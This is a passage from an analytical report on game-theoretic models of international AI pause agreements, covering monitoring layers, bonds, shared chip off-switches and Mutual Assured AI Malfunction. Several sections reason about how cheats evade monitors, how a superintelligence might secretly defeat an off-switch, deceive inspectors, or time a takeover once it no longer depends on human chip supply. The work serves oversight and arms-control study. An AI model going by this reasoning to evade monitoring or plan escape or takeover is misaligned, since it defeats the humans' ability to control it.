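The time available can shrink even while both sides keep their promises. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development for 36 months. One starts six months behind the other. Each can keep the pause or secretly advance, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
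|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The numbers come from assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of the technology another 4. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

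If one country catches the other in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The detection formula then gives a threshold of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Monitoring could therefore deter the follower even if it took 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

That is a low standard, and a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's assumed price would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

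The follower's catch-up time is the longest that the leader can take to detect a secret advance and respond. (Gan calls this the response window, counting from the start of the cheating instead of from its detection.) It shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. Neither country's AI improves, but a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The countries must then pay for more monitoring:

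| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation becomes impossible to support once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9. Other assumptions move that date:

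| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting the leader's programme takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

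Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the value of cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until the remaining pause is too short for a cheater to catch up, and the model stops there.

These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The follower's lag and its initial catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to catch a cheating leader and assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm.

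The model's assumption that overtaking a paused leader is a strategic victory is especially questionable. In the same example, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. The AI Futures Project's scenario implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, twice the 40 percent used in the game. At 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible and monitoring could not deter the follower, however good it was. Cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less deadly, until month 10.4.

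Cheating in Gan's game is also slow, because the cheater has to catch up with a rival's research. A cyberattack could take much less time to prepare. If the victim had only one month to detect the preparations and respond, the same game would require monitoring that cost about seven times what each country gains from cooperating.

### Whether anyone would want to cheat

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. They think each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same, because a race could start a war, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give whoever controls the AI enough power to end democracy at home.

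In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two payoffs the wrong way round for a trust dilemma.) A state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine.

They think imperfect verification would be enough because this threshold is so low. Suppose a state initially sees a 5 percent chance that its rival is holding back, and the rival then passes an inspection that misses 40 percent of cheats. The state's estimate rises to about 12 percent, which is just enough for it to hold back too.

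Another of their examples shows how the choice could go the other way. The United States believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers that as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds the superintelligence, accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one. Monitoring that lowered its estimate for China below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

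The disagreement with Gan depends on how dangerous leaders think it would be to advance alone. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. Above 34 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, cheating would be worth less than cooperating, and Gan's game would also be a trust dilemma. A government that trusts its own engineers might never put the danger that high. A superintelligence planning a first strike would also have less reason than a government to worry about losing control of AI.

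Katzke and Futerman expect cheating to be hard to hide because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres. They acknowledge that hiding it could become easier if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

### Six layers of monitoring

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent ways to check how states use AI chips. Three rely on equipment and three on people.

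| Layer | What it could catch | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False or missing records of what the chips ran | Not ready, because attackers can probably defeat current designs |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Work that doesn't match the owner's declaration | Not ready, and the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors such as power meters, with reruns of sampled work | Large undeclared jobs on known chips | Not ready, and small jobs could hide within the margin of error |
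| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing insider knows about | Could start soon, but a small, loyal team might never talk |
| Interviews with staff | Violations that staff reveal by contradicting each other | Could start soon, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations that spies, hacking or intercepted messages reveal | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

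A cheat could lie about what its chips did, openly declare forbidden work and hope that nobody noticed, run undeclared work in a known data centre, or build a hidden one. It will choose whichever method is least likely to be caught. If monitoring would catch 90 percent of cheats who tried any of the first three but only 30 percent of those who built a hidden data centre, the effective detection rate is 30 percent, which is too low to deter cheating in the example that required 40 percent.

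Several layers can guard against the same weakness. If each of the six had an independent 20 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have about a 74 percent chance. But equipment in known data centres reveals little about an undeclared site. If only the three layers that rely on people applied there, the combined chance would be about 49 percent.

Those three layers depend on how many people know about the project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, a project with 287 people would have about a 6 percent chance of staying secret, while one with ten people would have a 90 percent chance. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects could need far fewer people.

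Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AIs that do engineering work to report violations, as human whistleblowers do. Someone could remove this behaviour from the AIs, but that person might then report having done so. The researchers designed the whole system for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and most of its layers would struggle to detect a small team or a single AI planning an attack.

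### Projects too small to find

As dangerous projects became smaller, inspectors would lose track of hidden computing power first, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Satellites can reliably find data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

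Sales records help to track advanced AI chips, but they are incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It had located the data centres for only about 15 percent of the total, though it was looking just for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

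New chips would be easier to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, hidden chips would mostly be a problem at the start of an agreement. A state that expected an agreement would have reason to hide some chips beforehand.

Research is harder to detect than large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of those methods. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips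 to test its results.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including resident inspectors, sting operations, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member state at short notice, but no member has ever used that right.

Rivals may not want to rely on a shared inspectorate. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China each run their own verification. It would also forbid them to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensors, a rule borrowed from Cold War arms treaties.

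### When inspection helps an attacker

Monitoring can make a first strike easier by showing a rival what to hit. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but revealing that much may also threaten the state's security.

Inspections might not have to reveal much to cause trouble. In the earlier example, peace was possible only for shares between 0.45 and 0.55. If each side learned enough from inspections about the other's weak points to raise its chance of winning with a first strike by more than five percentage points, no division would keep the peace.

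Baker and colleagues are less worried about revealing where data centres are. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that states can protect known sites with physical defences and threats of retaliation. Satellites can find the largest data centres anyway. Maps of the networks inside data centres, or lists of their backup systems, would probably be much more useful to an attacker than their locations.

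Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would reveal less about a state's military than limits on military AI in general. Inspectors could visit the largest training centres without seeing how an army uses AI, if the state kept its military systems elsewhere. Keeping them separate would be harder if developers trained their most powerful models for both civilian and military customers. Cryptographic proofs could let inspectors check systems while revealing less about them, but would only cover systems that the state had declared.

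A state would be wise to protect the forces and backups it needs to retaliate before it lets inspectors in. It could also let them see more of its research centres than of its defences.

### How a stronger side can reassure a weaker one

Even perfect monitoring might only confirm that a rival is about to become dominant. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could then convince other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them.

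Paying a large sum to show good faith would not work. Suppose the leader would lose 3 in a preventive war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 10 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would pay up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 13, because it would also keep its chance to dominate, so it could match any payment a restrained leader would make.

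A penalty for breaking the promise would work better, but it would have to exceed the 10 an aggressive leader could gain. Damage to the leader's reputation is unlikely to be enough, since a dominant state would depend less on what others thought of it. Patell and Guest also consider having the leader place valuable assets with a third party, which would return them only if the leader kept its word.

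Some of these proposals could start soon. For example, the United States could give Congress more control over first strikes, or tell its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. The wording would need care. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack by autonomous weapons.

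A stronger guarantee would be to make domination impossible, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest point out that rivals would have to confirm that every known system would refuse, that no secret systems existed, and that none of the systems would help build a successor without the same limits. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply train it to stop refusing. Even a system that refused to plan an attack might invent something that made one possible.

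They also discuss Drexler's idea of weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such a weapon would have to detect whether an attack had really happened, and both its owner and its enemies would have reasons to feed it false information. A weapon that switched itself off outside a certain area would be easier to check, because it would only need to detect its own location. These weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the owner's arsenal.

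A superintelligence trying to reassure humans would face the same problems. Years of helpful work might be a small sacrifice compared with what it could gain by taking over, so an aggressive system could be just as helpful as a peaceful one. Its intentions could also change when it modified or replaced itself. Limits on what it could physically reach would be more convincing than helpfulness, as long as humans could keep those limits in place.

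### Monitoring between superintelligences

Inspections designed for human projects might be far too slow. Suppose inspectors visit at a random time each month and never miss a violation in progress. They would always catch preparations that took a year, but would catch one-day preparations only about 3 percent of the time.

Monitoring equipment might also fail. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protected computing in 2024 alone, and a superintelligence could probably find more. The three layers that depend on human staff would detect very little if no humans took part in the work.

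Physical limits would last longer, because superintelligences would still need chips and electricity. Monitors could track new chips from the factory for as long as the AI systems relied on today's suppliers. But tracking would mainly reveal large increases in capacity, because a system that already had enough chips could plan an attack without adding any.

Superintelligences would probably have to build their own monitors. Continuous checking by AI could be much faster and cheaper than human inspection, and in Gan's model cheaper monitoring keeps cooperation possible for longer. Baker and colleagues note that AI auditors could invent new tests during an audit, and that their owners could wipe any secrets from their memory afterwards. Scher adds that closely watching AIs that do research would raise fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. But these AIs are also easier to copy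 and hide. The systems under inspection would be getting better at deception too, and nobody knows whether they or the monitors would improve faster.

Detecting hidden preparations in time might be hardest for rivals of equal strength, even though neither would have to trust a stronger power. In Gan's model, a follower has to close a gap before it can overtake the leader, which gives the leader time to notice. If the two start level, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so cooperation can work only if a small lead is not decisive. It lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months, but can't begin if six months is enough.

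If a monitor gave only a few hours' warning, governments might have to let machines respond without human approval. That would remove the kind of judgment Petrov used in 1983 when he decided that an alarm was false. Rivals could instead slow down the attack itself, for example by agreeing to send all commands from their most powerful systems to outside networks through jointly controlled gateways that hold each command for a day. This would give monitors and people more time, but it would also delay urgent legitimate work, including defence against cyberattacks, and it would not slow a system that could reach outside networks another way.

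## Critical assets as security for a promise not to attack

Slowing down an attack gives the victim time to respond, but an attacker that expects to win may not fear the response. It has more reason to hold back if it has already put something valuable at risk. Rulers once used hostages for this purpose, and an AI system could use its data centres, supplies or money in a similar way.

### From hostages to bonds

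In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes how rulers gave their enemies hostages to make their promises believable. He sees the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of this practice. Each side can destroy the other's cities, so each holds the other's population hostage without moving anyone. A Belfer Center article about Schelling describes a similar puzzle, in which an American president wants to prove that he won't launch a surprise attack. The solution is to send every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia for a year.

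Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade. He distinguished credible commitments, which protect a relationship that benefits both parties, from credible threats, which one party uses to gain an advantage.

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) gives a simple model of trust secured by a bond. One player decides whether to trust another, who can honour the trust for a payoff of R or abuse it for a larger payoff of T. Before the first player decides, the second can post a bond that it values at K and loses only if it abuses the trust. Abuse is then worth T − K, so the second player honours the trust if K is greater than T − R. It chooses to post the bond because otherwise the first player would not trust it and it would get less than R. In the earlier first-strike example, peace is worth 0.5 to each side and a lone attack 0.55,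 so a side would not attack a peaceful rival if attacking meant the certain loss of a bond it valued at more than 0.05.

A critical asset can secure a promise not to attack only if its owner values it and would lose it by attacking, even if the attack succeeded. The other side must also be unable to take the asset while the owner keeps the promise.

A hostage is poor security if the one who gives it doesn't value it enough. David Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how John Marshal, a medieval English nobleman, gave King Stephen his young son as a hostage and then broke his word. When the king threatened to hang the boy, Marshal replied that he could have more sons. An AI with backup copies could say the same about any one of them. The computers it runs on would be better hostages, because it can't copy those.

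The danger of robbery depends on what the asset is worth to whoever holds it. Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job. Leaving the job would mean moving again, so the house makes the employee more likely to stay, but the employer has no use for it and so no reason to take it. A holder would have more reason to take a building full of AI chips. In ordinary dealings it can help to give the bond to the victim as compensation, and experiments have found that this makes people much more willing to trust. But a successful first strike may leave nobody to compensate, so it is safer to choose an asset that the holder can't use.

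A secret can also serve as a hostage. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim could confess to something shameful, giving the kidnapper material for blackmail. An AI could likewise tell its rival a secret that would harm the AI if exposed. But the most harmful secrets are probably flaws in the AI's defences, and revealing those would make a first strike against it easier.

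### How much a bond can change

In the earlier example, the first-strike advantage is 0.4 and the two sides' combined costs of war are 0.3, so peace falls short by 0.1 of the prize. Suppose each side posts a bond worth b. An attacker loses its bond with probability f, and a peaceful side loses its bond to a false alarm with probability a. The bond then reduces the value of attacking by fb and the value of peace by ab, so the condition becomes

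p_F − p_S ≤ c_A + c_B + 2(f − a)b.

The table applies this to the example, where the bonds have to add at least 0.1.

| Value of each bond | Attacker loses it | Peaceful owner loses it | Total added by both bonds | Is peace possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | Never | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.05, because of backup copies | 50% | Never | 0.05 | No |
| 0.2 | 50% | 10% | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 0.08 | No |
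| 0.2, but an attacker also captures its rival's bond and gains 0.1 | 50% | Never | 0 | No |

Larger bonds can make up for some false alarms. With a 30 percent chance of a false alarm, bonds of 0.25 would be just enough. But Raub shows that a bond also has an upper limit if its owner can lose it by accident. Each side gets 0.5 from peace and 0.35 from war, so peace is worth 0.15 more than war. At the same 30 percent rate, a side that posts more than 0.5 expects to lose more than that 0.15. If peaceful owners lose their bonds as often as attackers do, no bond of any size helps.

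A superintelligence would also find it hard to post a bond worth a fifth of the prize, because if it won, it could rebuild the assets it had lost. Its loss would then be the delay. An attacker that has to wait y years before it can use what it has won loses a share of 1 − δ^y of the value, where δ is its discount factor per year. At δ = 0.95, a wait of between four and five years removes a fifth of the value. At δ = 0.99, the wait would have to be 22 years, so replaceable assets restrain a more patient AI less.

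### Data centres within reach

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes cut the power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that an attacker can shut down a large computing cluster by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. Data centres are expensive, hard to hide and easy to damage, which makes them suitable security for a promise not to attack.

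The location of AI data centres is a strategic choice as well as a commercial one. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. Brookings warns that host countries could gain leverage over American decisions, and that moving the computing elsewhere would be expensive. A no-first-strike arrangement would create such leverage on purpose. Two rivals could each put some of their data centres on the other's territory, or both could build in a third country that had agreed to cut off an attacker's access to its data centres.

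A rival that hosts the assets can act on its own evidence, but a successful first strike might leave it unable to act. A third country is more likely to survive, but it would have to decide who had attacked, and either side could bribe or threaten it. Its laws might also let it demand data from the companies it hosts, so even a peaceful owner could lose its secrets.

A bond shouldn't include anything that its owner needs for defence. In the table's case where two bonds of 0.2 make peace possible, each side has a 0.7 chance of winning with a first strike. If being able to disable the other's data centres raised that chance to 0.75, the first-strike advantage would be 0.5. That equals the combined cost of war with the bonds, so only an equal split would keep the peace. Data centres used for training would probably be the safest choice for a bond. Brookings points out that training depends much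 less on location than answering users' requests does, and a side could manage without new training for a while in a crisis.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the holder responds. If a destroyed data centre takes two years to replace, one mistaken strike deprives the owner of as much computing time as 730 mistaken one-day power cuts. A holder able to cut the power can therefore act on weaker evidence than one that can only bomb the building.

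### Shared off-switches

An off-switch that both sides control would make this kind of reversible penalty easier to impose. One design stops the owner's chips when the rival sends a command. But a first strike could destroy the rival's ability to send that command, and the attacker would then keep the use of its computers.

In a better design, the chips would need regular permission from the rival to keep running. They would stop if permission stopped arriving, whether because the rival objected or because it no longer existed. An attacker would then lose its bond even after winning, but the rival could also stop a peaceful owner's chips at any time, or demand concessions for leaving them on. Two requirements for a bond therefore conflict, because making the penalty more certain to follow the rival's destruction also gives a surviving rival more power to abuse it.

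The two sides could reduce the problem by adding a neutral third party and letting the chips run only while any two of the three give permission. A rival alone couldn't shut down a peaceful owner's chips. After an attack, the neutral party would refuse permission, and the attacker's chips would stop even if the victim couldn't act. The neutral party would need protection from both sides and good evidence of who had attacked, such as signed records from both sides' networks. If it had been bribed, it could keep an attacker's chips running.

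The length of each permission also matters, because if it lasts a week, an attacker that wins on the first day has six days to remove the lock from its chips or find other chips. Shorter permissions leave less time, but ordinary network failures would stop peaceful work more often. If hospitals or power companies rely on the same chips, a false alarm also harms people outside the dispute.

Raub suggests that agreeing to post a bond can also be evidence of good faith, if posting it is harder for an untrustworthy party than for a trustworthy one. An AI that planned to attack would need its computers, so it should be reluctant to give a rival a switch that could stop them. But an AI that had secretly learned how to defeat the switch would agree at once, so its consent would be misleading in the most dangerous case.

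### Money in automatic contracts

Money is easier to put up as security than a data centre. Schelling describes a buyer who wants to convince a seller that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't go higher, which gives the seller reason to believe him. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off costs too much.

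A program on a shared public ledger could hold an AI's money and automatically destroy it if the AI attacked, so the contract would not depend on a person who might cancel it. Destroying the money is better than giving it to the other side, which might fake an attack to collect it.

The program can't detect an attack, so someone has to report it. An attacker that couldn't change the contract could still bribe, hack or kill whoever reports to it. As with the off-switch, the contract could require regular reports that no attack has occurred and treat a missing report as a violation. A false alarm would then cost the owner the whole deposit, unless the contract first froze the money for some time and let the owner appeal.

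The larger weakness is that money has value only while others accept it. An AI that controlled the world's factories and power stations would have little need to buy anything, so its deposit would be worth least to it in the case the bond is meant to prevent. Money could deter an AI that expected to keep trading after a small attack, but is unlikely to deter one trying to take total control.

### Electricity and chips

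An AI that depends on others for electricity or chips already risks losing them if it attacks. Grid operators can cut off a data centre as soon as they see convincing signs of an attack, and can reconnect it if they were wrong. But this dependence is fairly easy to escape. American developers are already building power plants beside their data centres, mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

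Chips are much harder to replace. In *The Game Theory of Cooperation*, the blogger dnhkng argues that a superintelligence would need human help with its chip supply for 10 to 20 years. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, needs extremely specialised machines, and relies on practical knowledge its engineers have never written down. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would therefore make more of them by cooperating at first.

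The argument relies on these payoffs, which dnhkng estimated. The first number is human output relative to a baseline of 1, and the second is the AI's total computing over 50 years, in FLOP-years (a year of computing at one operation per second).

| | AI cooperates | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 3, 10^27 | 0.3, 10^24 |
| **Humans refuse** | 0.5, 10^24 | 0.2, 10^23 |

Each side does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so peace is the only equilibrium. This result depends on payoffs that give neither side a reason to attack. The same payoffs make the humans' threat to stop working hard to believe, since humans who have been attacked get 0.3 if they keep cooperating and 0.2 if they refuse.

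The most doubtful number is the thousandfold loss of computing power the AI suffers when it attacks cooperative humans. It depends on the AI being unable to capture working factories and pay or force their engineers to run them. If the AI could build its own supply chain within 10 to 20 years, an attack would also delay its access to new chips rather than end it.

Suppose peace gives the AI half of the prize from now on. A successful attack gives it everything, but only after the delay, and a failed attack gives it nothing. The chance of success that would justify an attack is 0.5/δ^y:

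| Discount factor per year | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, the value dnhkng uses | 84% | No chance is high enough |
| 0.99 | 55% | 61% |

Dependence on chips strongly restrains an AI that discounts the future by 5 percent a year, but only modestly restrains a more patient AI. It is still probably the best bond available at first, because it already exists and backup copies of the AI don't weaken it.

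No single person or group controls this penalty. Thousands of engineers and suppliers would have to stop work together, which is easier after an obvious attack than after a suspected one. If they stopped because of a false alarm, everyone would be short of chips, including the people who raised it.

### What happens when the dependence ends

dnhkng accepts that "different dynamics apply" once the AI can supply itself. But if both sides can see that date coming, it can affect their choices long before it arrives.

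Suppose everyone knows that the dependence will end in ten years and the AI will then gain by attacking. The AI's best plan is to collect chips for ten years and attack afterwards. Humans who expect this would rather cut off the chips or strike in the tenth year. If the AI expects that, it would rather attack in the ninth, so the humans have reason to act in the eighth. The same reasoning continues back to the present, so neither side has a reason to begin cooperating.

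Real rivals don't know so exactly when the dependence will end, and this uncertainty helps sustain cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma near the start of this report, cooperation lasts if each side gives the next round a weight of at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 90 percent chance that the dependence lasts another year, the weight is 0.81. Cooperation fails once that chance falls below about 56 percent, so it would still end while the dependence was more likely than not to last another year. An AI that was secretly building its own factories would also know the end date better than its suppliers.

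In reply to the worry that the AI might turn on humans later, dnhkng argues that its incentive to cooperate grows over time, because it invests more in the relationship and learns more from human engineers. The investment does give the AI a reason to keep cooperating, but the learning reduces its incentive, because an AI that has absorbed the engineers' knowledge needs them less.

The chain of reasoning starts from the assumption that the AI would gain by attacking in the last year. That assumption would no longer hold if another bond were in place by then, so that each side preferred peace as long as the other kept it. The best use of the years of dependence would be to build that replacement.

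### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The bonds discussed so far need the owner's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which data centres become hostages without that consent, because rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

MAIM is harsh for a bond. The rival alone decides when to impose the penalty, based on its own intelligence about the project. After a false alarm, it would attack a peaceful project and might start a war. MAIM also penalizes progress, which is much harder to define than an attack.

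IAPS divides the prediction that MAIM will hold back AI development into three claims, using China and the United States as the example. China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70 percent likely), then respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent, so MAIM is a serious possibility but unreliable.

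Much of the criticism is that the proposal lacks a clear red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has one, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and finds that it doesn't meet them. A state could also expand its data centres and training runs in steps too small to justify an attack.

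The threat may also push rivals to strike early. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a state could block attacks once it reached superintelligence, so its rivals would have to act sooner, with less evidence. The essay warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." It adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

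Schelling's arithmetic shows how that nuclear logic worked. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate. To reduce the defender's force to that level, an attacker has to fire about 200 missiles if the defender has 200, 800 if it has 400, and 2,400 if it has 800. Larger and better-protected forces can therefore make a first strike less attractive, whereas MAIM requires the AI projects to stay easy to destroy.

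A state could leave its AI data centres exposed as security for its promise not to attack, while hiding the forces it would use to retaliate. The data centres would then be like cities in Cold War deterrence, which were hostages that neither side could protect, and the hidden forces would be like missiles. But the same AI may run both the data centres and the retaliatory forces, in which case exposing the data centres would also expose the state's ability to retaliate.

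Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the task is to add measures that make the standoff more stable. IAPS adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what a jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but this uncertainty probably makes it more careful. IAPS also argues that states would likely begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show where their limits were and leave time to negotiate.

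These are good answers to the claim that MAIM needs an exact line. They answer the worry about timing less well, because early cyberattacks would warn the leader to move its work underground or spread it over many sites, putting the assets out of reach before the threat became serious. To keep them within reach, IAPS suggests that supporters of MAIM build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security, however, would also help thieves and perhaps an AI trying to escape.

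States could reconcile MAIM with a promise not to strike first by agreeing in advance which limits on AI development to enforce, who checks compliance and which data centres a violator would lose. The threatened data centres would then serve as security for keeping to the limits. Without such an agreement, MAIM fits a no-first-strike arrangement less well than the mutual pledges not to attack each other's AI projects that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends.

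### Giving many states the switch

A variant of MAIM would spread the power to halt AI development among many countries. An international body would gather most of the advanced chips at a few closely monitored sites, and any large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch the chips off. The body could restrict a country's access to the most advanced models for minor violations and reduce its access to computing power for the gravest ones. As a last resort, a state could attack the sites, which would be far from cities.

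A simple calculation shows why a minority might be a sensible choice. Suppose there are 20 members. Each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly voting to stop a harmless project, and a 50 percent chance of recognising a dangerous one and voting to stop it. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a harmless project | Chance of stopping a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
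| 1 | 64% | Almost certain |
| 6 | 0.03% | 98% |
| 11 | Almost zero | 41% |

Requiring six votes leads to far fewer false alarms than letting any single state decide, and catches far more dangerous projects than a majority vote. But states don't judge independently, so one forged report could convince many of them at once. Six allies could also threaten to switch everything off unless they got what they wanted, which is the robbery problem with a group of states as the robber.

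The scheme would also have to deal with a country that refused to hand over its chips or took back those on its own territory. Off-switches inside the chips might still work, but if they didn't, the other members would have to choose between tolerating the violation and bombing the site. A superintelligence running at the shared sites could also try to influence the votes, and it would need to win over only 15 of the 20 members to make a shutdown impossible.
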